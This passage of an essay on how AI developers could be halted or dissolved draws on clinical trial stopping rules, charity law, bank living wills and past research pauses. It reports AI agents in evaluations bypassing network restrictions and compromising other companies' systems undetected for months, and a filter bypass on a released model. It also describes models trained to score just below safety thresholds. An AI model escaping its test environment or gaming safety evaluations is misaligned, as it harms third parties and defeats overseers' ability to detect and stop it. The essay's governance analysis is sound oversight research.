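The last column adds up to more than 5 per cent because some false alarms would show up at more than one look. Early on, the board needs overwhelming evidence to stop. By the last look, the threshold is only slightly stricter than the usual 1.96, even though the board has already looked four times.

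### The hormone trial of 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, tested whether taking oestrogen and progestin after the menopause prevents heart disease. Its researchers assigned 16,608 women to the hormones or a placebo and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. A monitoring board met twice a year.

The board used asymmetric O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Because a treatment could help in one way and harm in another, the board also tracked a "global index" that combined the main diseases the hormones might cause or prevent with deaths from other causes.

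By late 1999, the board had seen small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels. No stopping boundary had been crossed, so the trial continued, but in 2000 and again in 2001 the board had the researchers tell participants about the extra heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. At the tenth interim analysis, on 31 May 2002, the z-score for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 2.32. The global index also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping the trial, and participants were told to stop taking their pills that July, after an average of 5.2 years.

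For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about 8 more invasive breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 7 more heart attacks or deaths from coronary disease than in the placebo group. There were 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The risk to each woman was small, but millions of healthy women were taking these hormones, many of them hoping to protect their hearts.

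The boundary mattered because the evidence was not overwhelming on every measure. In a simpler analysis that gave later cases no extra weight, the increase in breast cancer fell just short of conventional significance. The researchers had chosen the weighted test when they designed the trial. If the board had chosen the test after seeing the data, defenders of the treatment could have accused it of picking the one that gave the answer it wanted.

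The board still used its own judgement alongside the rule. It weighed the breast cancer result against the benefits, and it let a parallel trial of oestrogen alone continue because the balance there was still uncertain. In 2004, the National Institutes of Health, which funded the programme, stopped that trial early too because it was worried about strokes, although no boundary had been crossed. In both trials, the researchers kept following the women after the treatment ended.

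### What an AI board would have to count

By the time the monitoring board stopped the hormone trial, 290 participants had developed invasive breast cancer. An AI board worried about losing control of a system can't wait for that to happen even once. It has to rely on warning signs, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills or an attempt to get around its restrictions, and experts disagree about how to interpret them.

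A warning sign can also go unrecognised. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's and another company's systems. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Even if a clear rule had required a halt whenever agents escaped from a test, for two months nobody would have known to apply it.

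The lack of a control group is just as serious. The hormone board could compare women who took the pills with similar women who didn't, but nobody can compare the world with a second one in which a particular company closed. Evaluators can run controlled experiments on narrower questions, for example by giving a model to half of a group of volunteers and seeing whether they get further with a dangerous task than the other half. They would learn something about misuse, but not about whether the company should close.

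A clinical trial also tests the same treatment from beginning to end, so its evidence accumulates, whereas an AI developer keeps replacing the model being tested. Reassuring results from last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary depends on adding up data about one treatment, so it can't be applied directly to AI development.

The warning about repeated looks does apply to AI evaluations. An evaluator who runs 50 tests on each of ten versions of a model makes 500 checks. If every version is harmless and each test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, about 25 of those checks will raise an alarm. A developer could reasonably start to ignore the alarms. The board should decide beforehand which few tests can trigger a halt and which should only lead to a closer look.

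The board also needs to judge how much harm a false alarm would do. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries make early stopping difficult, which is sensible when a premature result could mislead doctors for decades. A two-week halt to a training run does much less harm, and the company can restart afterwards, so the board could accept quite a high rate of false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. Dissolving the company on a false alarm would be disastrous for its purpose. Evidence that justifies a halt might fall far short of justifying dissolution, so the two decisions need different thresholds.

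A threshold can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before the halt trapped them, which pushed prices towards the limit. The rule shut the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. An AI developer close to a threshold would have similar reasons to rush a model's release before the next test, or to train the model until it scored just below the threshold.

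### Who can change the rule

A company that writes its own stopping rule can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Researchers also change the rules of clinical trials, but they usually don't know which group is doing better at the time, so they can't easily tailor the change to the result. AI developers see their test results and can then decide that the threshold was too strict.

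An oversight body could let managers tighten a stopping rule immediately but loosen one only with its approval. It could also apply any looser rule only to models whose training has not yet started, so that managers would have to argue for the change before they knew how those models would perform. A rule that nobody could ever change would be worse, because some of today's tests will probably turn out to measure the wrong thing.

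Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a power to stop something is only "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. A company could rehearse a halt every few months, as it would a fire drill, to check whether staff know who gives the order and whether an evaluator's warning reaches that person.

### An ending for a state-run AGI project

Writing the rules at the start would be easiest for a project that doesn't exist yet. Some Americans have called for a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make such a programme less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it would be wise.

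Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project define risk thresholds beyond which development must halt. At formal checkpoints, the developers would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. Like a sunset clause, this reverses the burden of proof, but it applies at each stage of the work instead of on a set date. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or to give an existing one wider access. A separate team, with no responsibility for managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint.

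Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities well before those capabilities reached the level that triggers a pause. This would give the board time to think, which is most of what advocates of stopping rules want. The thresholds are the weak point. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that AI companies had often left theirs vague. xAI, for instance, had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. The proposal is to set cautious reporting thresholds at first, while the project pays for the research needed to set better ones.

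Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to remain able to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they find compelling evidence that nobody can do it safely. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say they think a national project would be unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI under present conditions. They prefer an international halt until researchers are justifiably confident that they can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. But they also list questions that the leaders of a national project would need to answer, including how they could recognise that their strategy was too dangerous and how they could move to a safer one.

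Neither proposal relies on a fixed end date, though a government could easily add one. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so that legislators have to keep deciding whether to have an army. Congress could fund an AGI project on the same terms. The record of advisory committees suggests that Congress would probably renew the funding, but project leaders would have to justify the project every two years to legislators who could refuse to fund it.

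An end date would not be enough if the reason for the project disappeared before that date. Many Manhattan Project scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, there was good evidence that it would not. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but the project continued. An AGI project meant to stay ahead of a rival state would need a rule for what happens if the rival gives up or turns out never to have been close. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division to track adversaries' progress and prepare for diplomacy with them. Its analysts would probably be the first to learn that the race was over, so the rule should require them to tell the board, and require the board to vote again on whether to continue.

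## The case for leaving the decision to outsiders

When an oversight board votes on ending its project, its members are often also deciding whether to keep their own positions. Some people think this conflict of interest makes a board unfit to decide alone. A board may keep a useless project going because the board would close with it. It may also close a project early to leave investigators nobody to question, or to send the assets to an organisation its members prefer. The directors of the New York eye hospital planned to close the hospital and keep their board, and a judge could stop them only because the sale needed a court's approval.

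Outsiders needn't take over the whole decision. They could order the project to end, or they could only approve or refuse the board's proposal to end it, or decide where the assets go. Charity law has dealt with boards like this for centuries, and it relies mainly on the two milder powers.

### How charity law divides the decision

A charity's members or trustees normally vote first on whether to close it. In England and Wales, the members of an incorporated charity can close it with 75 per cent of the votes cast at a meeting, and in many charities the trustees are the only members. But the charity's constitution usually requires any remaining money to go to a charity with similar purposes, and the members can't change that clause without the Charity Commission's consent.

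American tax law has a similar aim. A charity exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) must commit its assets permanently to exempt purposes, such as education or the relief of poverty. If it dissolves, the assets must go to such purposes, to a government for public use, or wherever a court thinks they will best serve the charity's general purposes. Founders and directors can't keep the assets, so they have less to gain from closing it.

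A charity has no owners who could sue over a bad closure, so in the United States a state's attorney general acts for the public. In New York, a charity's board and any voting members adopt a plan for closing it and distributing its assets, and the attorney general or a judge must usually approve the plan. In California, a closing charity needs either the attorney general's agreement not to object or a court order before it gives its assets away.

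The Charity Commission can also order a charity to close, under a power that Parliament added in 2016. It must first open a formal inquiry and find misconduct, mismanagement or a need to protect the charity's property. It must then conclude that an order would be in the public interest, and either that the charity isn't operating or that closing it would better serve its purposes. An AI oversight body would have to reach a conclusion very similar to the one about purposes. But the Commission could rarely use this power to close an honest, well-run charity that no longer does any good, because it wouldn't find misconduct.

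### A gift to end slavery

Courts are most involved when a charitable purpose has failed and someone must choose a new one. Under the doctrine of cy-près, the court redirects the gift to a similar purpose, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did in the well-known case *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867).

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to trustees to spend on books, newspapers and lectures that would turn the public against slavery. By 1867, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. Jackson's relatives argued that the gift had failed and the money was theirs.

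Justice Horace Gray disagreed. Jackson had given the money for a lawful charitable purpose, and he had not told the trustees to use it in this one way or not at all. Gray held that when later events make such a donor's plan impracticable, a court should apply the money as near to the plan as possible instead of returning it to the heirs. Jackson's immediate purpose was to educate the public and his ultimate purpose was to improve the condition of Black Americans. In Gray's view, abolition had not fully accomplished either. The money went to an organisation that helped and taught formerly enslaved people in the South.

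Gray's reasoning makes it hard for a purpose to be complete, because a judge can usually find a broader, unfinished aim behind a narrow one. A court that read OpenAI's mission this way would be unlikely to conclude that humanity had benefited enough.

In England and Wales, the court or the Commission has to consider the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether the new purpose is useful in present conditions. For an AI developer, these considerations could conflict. If its purpose was to build AGI for humanity's benefit, the closest option would be to give its models to another developer with the same purpose. But if the first developer closed because nobody knew how to build AGI safely, that would defeat the reason for closing. The spirit of the gift would favour an institute that studies how to control AI.

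Under cy-près law, American courts traditionally redirect a gift only when its purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, though many states now add "wasteful". They don't normally redirect one just because another organisation would do a better job. A board that wanted to close because a rival was more careful would therefore get less help from this law than one whose goal had become impossible.

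### Weights, chips, staff and contracts

Charity law would cover little of an AI developer. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but the company that owns the models is not. If the company dissolved, it would pay its creditors and divide the rest among its stockholders. The Foundation would have to devote its share, about 26 per cent if the money is divided by equity, to charitable purposes. Its right to approve sales of material assets would let it block a sale of the models to an unsuitable buyer, but it couldn't make stockholders give the models away. Anthropic's trust owns a single share, so it would have almost nothing to pass on.

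If the company were insolvent, the person winding it up would have to raise as much money as possible for creditors, which may be quite different from what the mission requires.

| Asset | What creditors would want | What a closure on grounds of danger would require |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A sale to the highest bidder | Deletion, or custody by someone who will not deploy them |
| Chips | A quick sale, probably to another developer | A sale or loan to safety researchers, or at least to a buyer doing other work |
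| Staff | Dismissal, apart from those needed for the sale | Pay for those who can close the systems safely |
| Customers' contracts | Transfer to a buyer | Service until customers have found a replacement |
| Contracts for computing power | The cheapest way out | A release negotiated long before the closure |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If an AI company goes bankrupt, its liquidator may struggle to establish what there is to sell. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, warns that a bankrupt company's AI assets may combine its own code and data with parts licensed from others. Another firm, Baker Donelson, thinks it may be impossible to transfer weights without someone's consent or a regulator's clearance. The liquidator would still have a strong reason to try to sell them. According to *When Does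 Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), AI start-ups' assets are mostly intangible or consist of their employees' skills, and victims of a disaster that bankrupted one would probably receive only part of what it owed them.

Ordering a company to delete its models has precedents. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law interrupts AI systems, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) points out that an outsider can't readily confirm such a deletion, because weights are easy to copy and further training can disguise a copy. The Commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement. Deletion also doesn't help once other people have the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation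 Models* (2025) notes that a developer that releases or leaks a model's weights can't decommission the systems other people build with them.

Deleting the weights immediately might also destroy evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the weights when the government orders a stop. An oversight body could compromise by giving a sealed copy to a custodian, with instructions to delete it once investigators and courts have finished. The custodian must have excellent security and no interest in running the model, which probably rules out most of the organisations equipped to hold it.

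Politicians and commentators have mainly considered what should happen when a developer runs out of money. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that the Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a nonbinding resolution in October 2026 under which failing AI companies would go through bankruptcy without a federal rescue. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail and run them as national laboratories. Neither proposal was meant for a company that closes because its work is too dangerous. Bankruptcy would tend to sell the models to the highest bidder, and nationalisation would keep the work going under public control.

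The developer may not own some of the equipment. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, an op-ed by Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, describes how separate companies often own data centres and borrow to build them, while a technology company pays rent. One such company has issued $27.3 billion of debt, maturing in 2049, for a campus in Louisiana that Meta has agreed to lease. If such a tenant closed, the lenders would presumably look for another company that needed a great deal of computing power.

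### A living will for an AI developer

Regulators faced a comparable problem after governments found in 2008 that they could not let large banks fail without endangering everyone else. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 made the largest American banks write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how each could be closed in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review these plans. If both agencies find that a plan isn't credible and the bank doesn't correct it, they can demand more capital or restrict the bank's growth. If the bank still hasn't complied after two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

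The regulators have used these powers. In April 2016, they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. That December, they found that Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short, and barred the bank from setting up new international bank entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries until it produced a better one. A plan can still go unused. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for resolving it but arranged a sale to UBS instead.

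Wee's op-ed discusses some of the same issues for AI, including a "continuity-funding gap", in which a failing provider may not have enough usable money in time to maintain a service, transfer it or shut it down safely. When UKCloud, which supplied computing to British public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in 2022, the British government provided £20 million in working capital. Customers had moved to other suppliers by the following February, reportedly without unexpected disruption. Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, kept running through its 2023 bankruptcy with help from lenders who had committed up to $200 million. Builder.ai, a software developer, entered insolvency proceedings in 2025 after its lender had seized most of its cash, and little is known about what happened to customers' unfinished projects.

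Perez proposes a binding plan for interrupting a single AI system. Everyone whose cooperation would be needed to stop the system, such as the developer and its cloud providers, would agree to the plan before deployment.

A bank's living will is a plan meant to keep payments moving while the bank is wound down. An AI developer that closed for safety reasons would need a plan that stops its models but gives a hospital that relies on one enough time to replace it. The plan would have to list every copy of the weights, name the people able to delete them, and set money aside for the developer's last months of operation. Regulators could also borrow a sanction from banking and forbid a developer to train a larger model until they found its plan credible. That would give the developer a reason to write a good plan while it still had money and staff.

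### The June 2026 directive

Governments can already stop parts of an AI company's business, sometimes within hours. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

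The government pointed to a way to get past the filters but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It then trained a new filter to block the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

The directive relied on export controls, and lawyers disagree about whether these apply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not made the order public. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is more sceptical, arguing that letting people use a model shouldn't count as releasing it merely because a rival could train a copy on its answers, just as letting people use a program doesn't count as releasing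 its source code even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct it.

An executive order signed a week earlier had expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The government therefore had no purpose-made procedure, but it still halted the main products of Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, over a weekend. It did not try to stop Anthropic's research or close the company.

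### European regulators, attorneys general and a lawsuit

The European Commission has clearer powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. But these powers cover only the European market, so a company could comply and still train its next model in America.

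American states can in principle go further. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for abuse of its powers, and the court can then have the company wound up. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so the attorney general, as an outsider, could seek to end either of them without a vote by its directors or stockholders. Attorneys general seldom ask for such a drastic remedy against a large working business, and the court would need evidence of serious abuse. There might be no such evidence against a company that obeyed the law while its models grew more dangerous.

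Investigations are much more common. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the company, lists a California investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also describes the Federal Trade Commission's October 2026 demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI also gives the state's attorney general regular information, but no power to close anything.

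On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Under those laws, judges can order a business to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of it. The judge would also have to treat a harm that has not yet happened as a reason to stop five companies' research.

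If the nonprofits won, the order would prevent any of the five companies from taking over another's work, so part of the replacement argument would no longer apply. But developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could continue.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez wanted to know what stops AI systems that cause harm. He took a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and set aside 80 incidents to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately classified the other 1,400 using the same written instructions. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

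| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private organisation's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Governments and courts made 99 of the 241 stops, more than private organisations made voluntarily. This count may overstate the outsiders' share, because court orders are public, whereas a company that quietly withdraws a product before it hurts anyone will probably never appear in the database. These missing withdrawals also make stops look rarer than they are. Perez also didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already over, as when a shopping centre docked its security robots some days after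 one had run into a child.

Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that 632 could have been stopped but that something necessary was missing. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of these and technology in 126. Supporters of outside control could read this as a strong case for new legal powers, but the result depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Among agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. A judge's order would not have helped in those 30 cases, because nobody had the means to carry it out in time.

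The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed their answer in five. The finding that most incidents had no stop is therefore more reliable than the explanation of why.

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of these, from the European Union, Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. Only one, the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw models, applies to the general-purpose models that AI systems are built on. No instrument specifies who may authorise a system's return or on what evidence. The stops Perez catalogues range from switching off a running system to holding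 back the development of a new one. They don't include closing a developer, so an outsider who wanted to do that would have to rely on general company law.

### A supervisor with a contract

New legislation could take years, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories begin by giving an outsider the right to stop them by contract. An independent supervisor inside each laboratory would hold this right and would not report to the chief executive. Participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

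The contract is the second stage of their plan. For now, they ask laboratories only to publish who can stop what, who made each important decision, and how long it took to build and to check each new system. Legislation would come third. They compare this plan with American banking before the country had a central bank, when New York's banks examined one another through a clearing house that could suspend or expel a member. Statutes later replaced much of that system.

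Rosenbacke and colleagues expect laboratories to try to avoid being stopped. A company that stood to lose years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers refuse to deal with laboratories that have no supervisor, and that the right to stop a project take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories have signed. They accept that these measures will bind only laboratories that are willing to comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, takes a similar view of private assurance generally, and argues that government must always keep the authority to act when private assurance fails.

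A supervisor might also never use the power. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. So Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives them a stake in the idea.

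None of this would let the supervisor close the company. Under a similar contract, a company could agree to an outside review, perhaps every two years, of whether it should continue at all. The contract could make the review public, but dissolving the company would still require votes by its directors and stockholders.

### Whether outsiders know enough

A common objection is that outsiders can't see what is happening inside an AI company. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Supervisors with full access would still need a laboratory's help to interpret what they saw, and many people qualified for the job have worked for a laboratory or will want to. Governments also lack staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework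 under which the government's AI testing centre would have to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

How much outsiders need to know depends on the decision. They can sometimes order a halt while knowing very little. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. OpenAI identified the source four days later. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, aviation regulators grounded the aircraft before anyone had established the cause. They let it fly again only after Boeing had changed the software and the regulators had checked the changes.

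Deciding whether to end a company takes a lot of knowledge, because someone has to judge whether its work can ever be made safe and what its rivals would do if it closed. A regulator that receives confidential reports from every developer might be better at making these judgments than any one company's board, though it would be worse at noticing early signs of trouble inside one laboratory.

### Whether outsiders would act for the right reasons

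Outsiders have interests too. The 737 MAX was an American aircraft, and the American regulator was the last of the main aviation authorities to ground it, two days after China. A government that relies on an AI company for its defence, or wants it to beat a foreign rival, may be equally slow to order a halt.

A government may also act too quickly, or for reasons that have little to do with safety. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes an informal White House request about Mythos. The government had no specific legal authority for the request and had stated no thresholds. Anthropic could have refused, but its relations with the administration were already poor and it had reason not to make them worse. After the June directive, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the "least answerable instrument"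 the government had. CEPA, a think tank on European affairs, argued that the order had hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

None of this proves that the government acted out of hostility to Anthropic, but it is difficult to tell because the order was secret and no evidence was published. Anthropic did not oppose outside control as such. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Amodei had called for compulsory testing by independent evaluators two days before the letter arrived. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

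Perez would give agencies such emergency powers. An order would have to state its reasons, name the activity it stops, set conditions for resuming, and expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The company could ask for a prompt review. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that lawmakers who want shutdown switches have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when this would be justified.

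A drawback of court review is that judges may strike down a sensible precaution. In 2010, a federal judge blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then withdrew its order and issued another with much the same effect. An agency that halts all advanced AI training after an accident at one company would likely face the same argument.

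Outsiders who can approve an ending can also refuse one. Fried told the hospital's directors that closure had to be a last resort, and he would not let them sell. A judge who applied that reasoning to an AI developer might tell frightened directors to find a buyer for their models instead of shutting down. Legislators could guard against this by letting outsiders decide what happens to the assets but barring them from ordering a company to resume training in the meantime.

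## Whether stopping one project stops the activity

The replacement argument depends largely on how much of a closed company's work would move to its rivals. No leading AI company has closed for the sake of its mission, so the best evidence comes from scientists who gave up research they or others thought dangerous. Many of them stopped together, by agreement. A company that closes alone has no such agreement, so the most useful cases are those in which one group stopped first.

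### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg put off the experiment, but in 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, published a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Soon many laboratories could do the kind of work Berg had postponed.

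In July 1974, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that inserted DNA from animal viruses. They could not enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that, after a seven-month pause, most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the precautions into rules for the institutions it supported.

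Complying was fairly easy. The letter left most of biology alone and promised a conference within months, and most of the scientists depended on public grants. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In 1978, Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria using synthetic genes, which the NIH rules restricted much less than natural human ones. If Berg and his colleagues had waited until then to write their letter, they would have been asking companies to stop competing to make a valuable drug.

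The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which first met the day after Asilomar ended. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee helped write the rules and then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. It later reviewed proposals for gene therapy, in which doctors alter a patient's genes, and approved the first trial in 1990. In 1996, NIH's director proposed abolishing the committee. After objections, NIH kept it but took away its power to approve trials. From 2014 it reviewed only exceptional trials, and in 2019 NIH ended its reviews because other regulators already covered gene therapy. NIH renamed the committee and asked it to advise on emerging technologies instead.

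The committee gave scientists a way to resume research they had stopped, and NIH took away the committee's powers once that research had become routine.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011, two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, and it appears to have held. The field was small, and its most important researchers had signed. But the same researchers also decided when the pause should end, declaring in January 2013 that work could resume in countries that had settled their safety rules.

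The American government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH told researchers on 21 projects to stop and later let 10 of the projects continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such experiments. The pause covered only federal money, so researchers with other funding could carry on throughout.

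Even for federally funded research, the scope of the pause depended heavily on definitions. In 2016, NIH considered whether the pause covered hybrid bat coronaviruses that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was making with help from an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. NIH decided it did not, on the condition that the researchers stop and report the result if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021, NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

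In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, which they failed to do by the order's 120-day deadline. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. Trump also asked for a plan to govern research that receives no federal money, which the 2014 funding pause could not cover.

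### Harvard's balloon

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) is a closer parallel to an AI company that closes alone, because a single group stopped and it had its own oversight body. Its scientists, led by Frank Keutsch and David Keith at Harvard, wanted to study solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known method is to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The team planned to release about two kilograms of chalk dust or a similar material from a balloon and see how it behaved. A researcher cited by Grist said an airliner emits more than that every minute.

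Opponents were mostly worried about where the geoengineering research would lead. If the world relied on geoengineering for decades and then stopped, temperatures could rise very quickly. An activity that is easy to stop as an experiment could therefore become dangerous to stop once the world depends on it.

In 2019, about five years after the scientists first proposed the experiment, Harvard set up an independent advisory committee. Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance* sets out the committee's terms. The committee could review the experiment's scientific importance, its risks and the need to consult the public, and it published its findings. The members were unpaid, and Harvard's geoengineering programme provided up to $335,000 for their activities. Harvard and the researchers intended to respond to the committee's first report before beginning field experiments, but they did not promise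 to follow its advice.

Only Harvard or the researchers could cancel the project. They said they would do so if continuing would endanger Harvard's goal of an "international, transparent, and sustainable" programme of geoengineering research. The committee could have recommended cancellation for any reason, but Harvard had committed to acting only for the good of the research programme. A board with similar terms at an AI company could stop a project that embarrassed the company, but it would struggle to argue that nobody should do that kind of work.

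### The test in Sweden

The team planned its first flight for June 2021 in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test only the balloon and its equipment, without releasing any particles. That February, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people across the region, demanded that the researchers cancel the flight. Three Swedish environmental groups also signed the council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*.

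Accounts differ over who stopped the flight. Grist reported that the committee had the final say, but its terms gave it no such power. Kahn and Levien (2021) report in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* that the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was going to launch the balloon, suspended the test with Harvard's agreement. The committee recommended consulting people in Sweden first. Shuchi Talati, a former committee member, writes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) that the researchers called the test off because of the Saami leaders' opposition and the committee's advice.

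On any of these accounts, the flight needed several organisations to cooperate, and one refusal could ground it. By contrast, closing OpenAI or Anthropic requires the consent of several groups. That difference probably matters more than the formal powers of the committee, which delayed an experiment it had no authority to stop.
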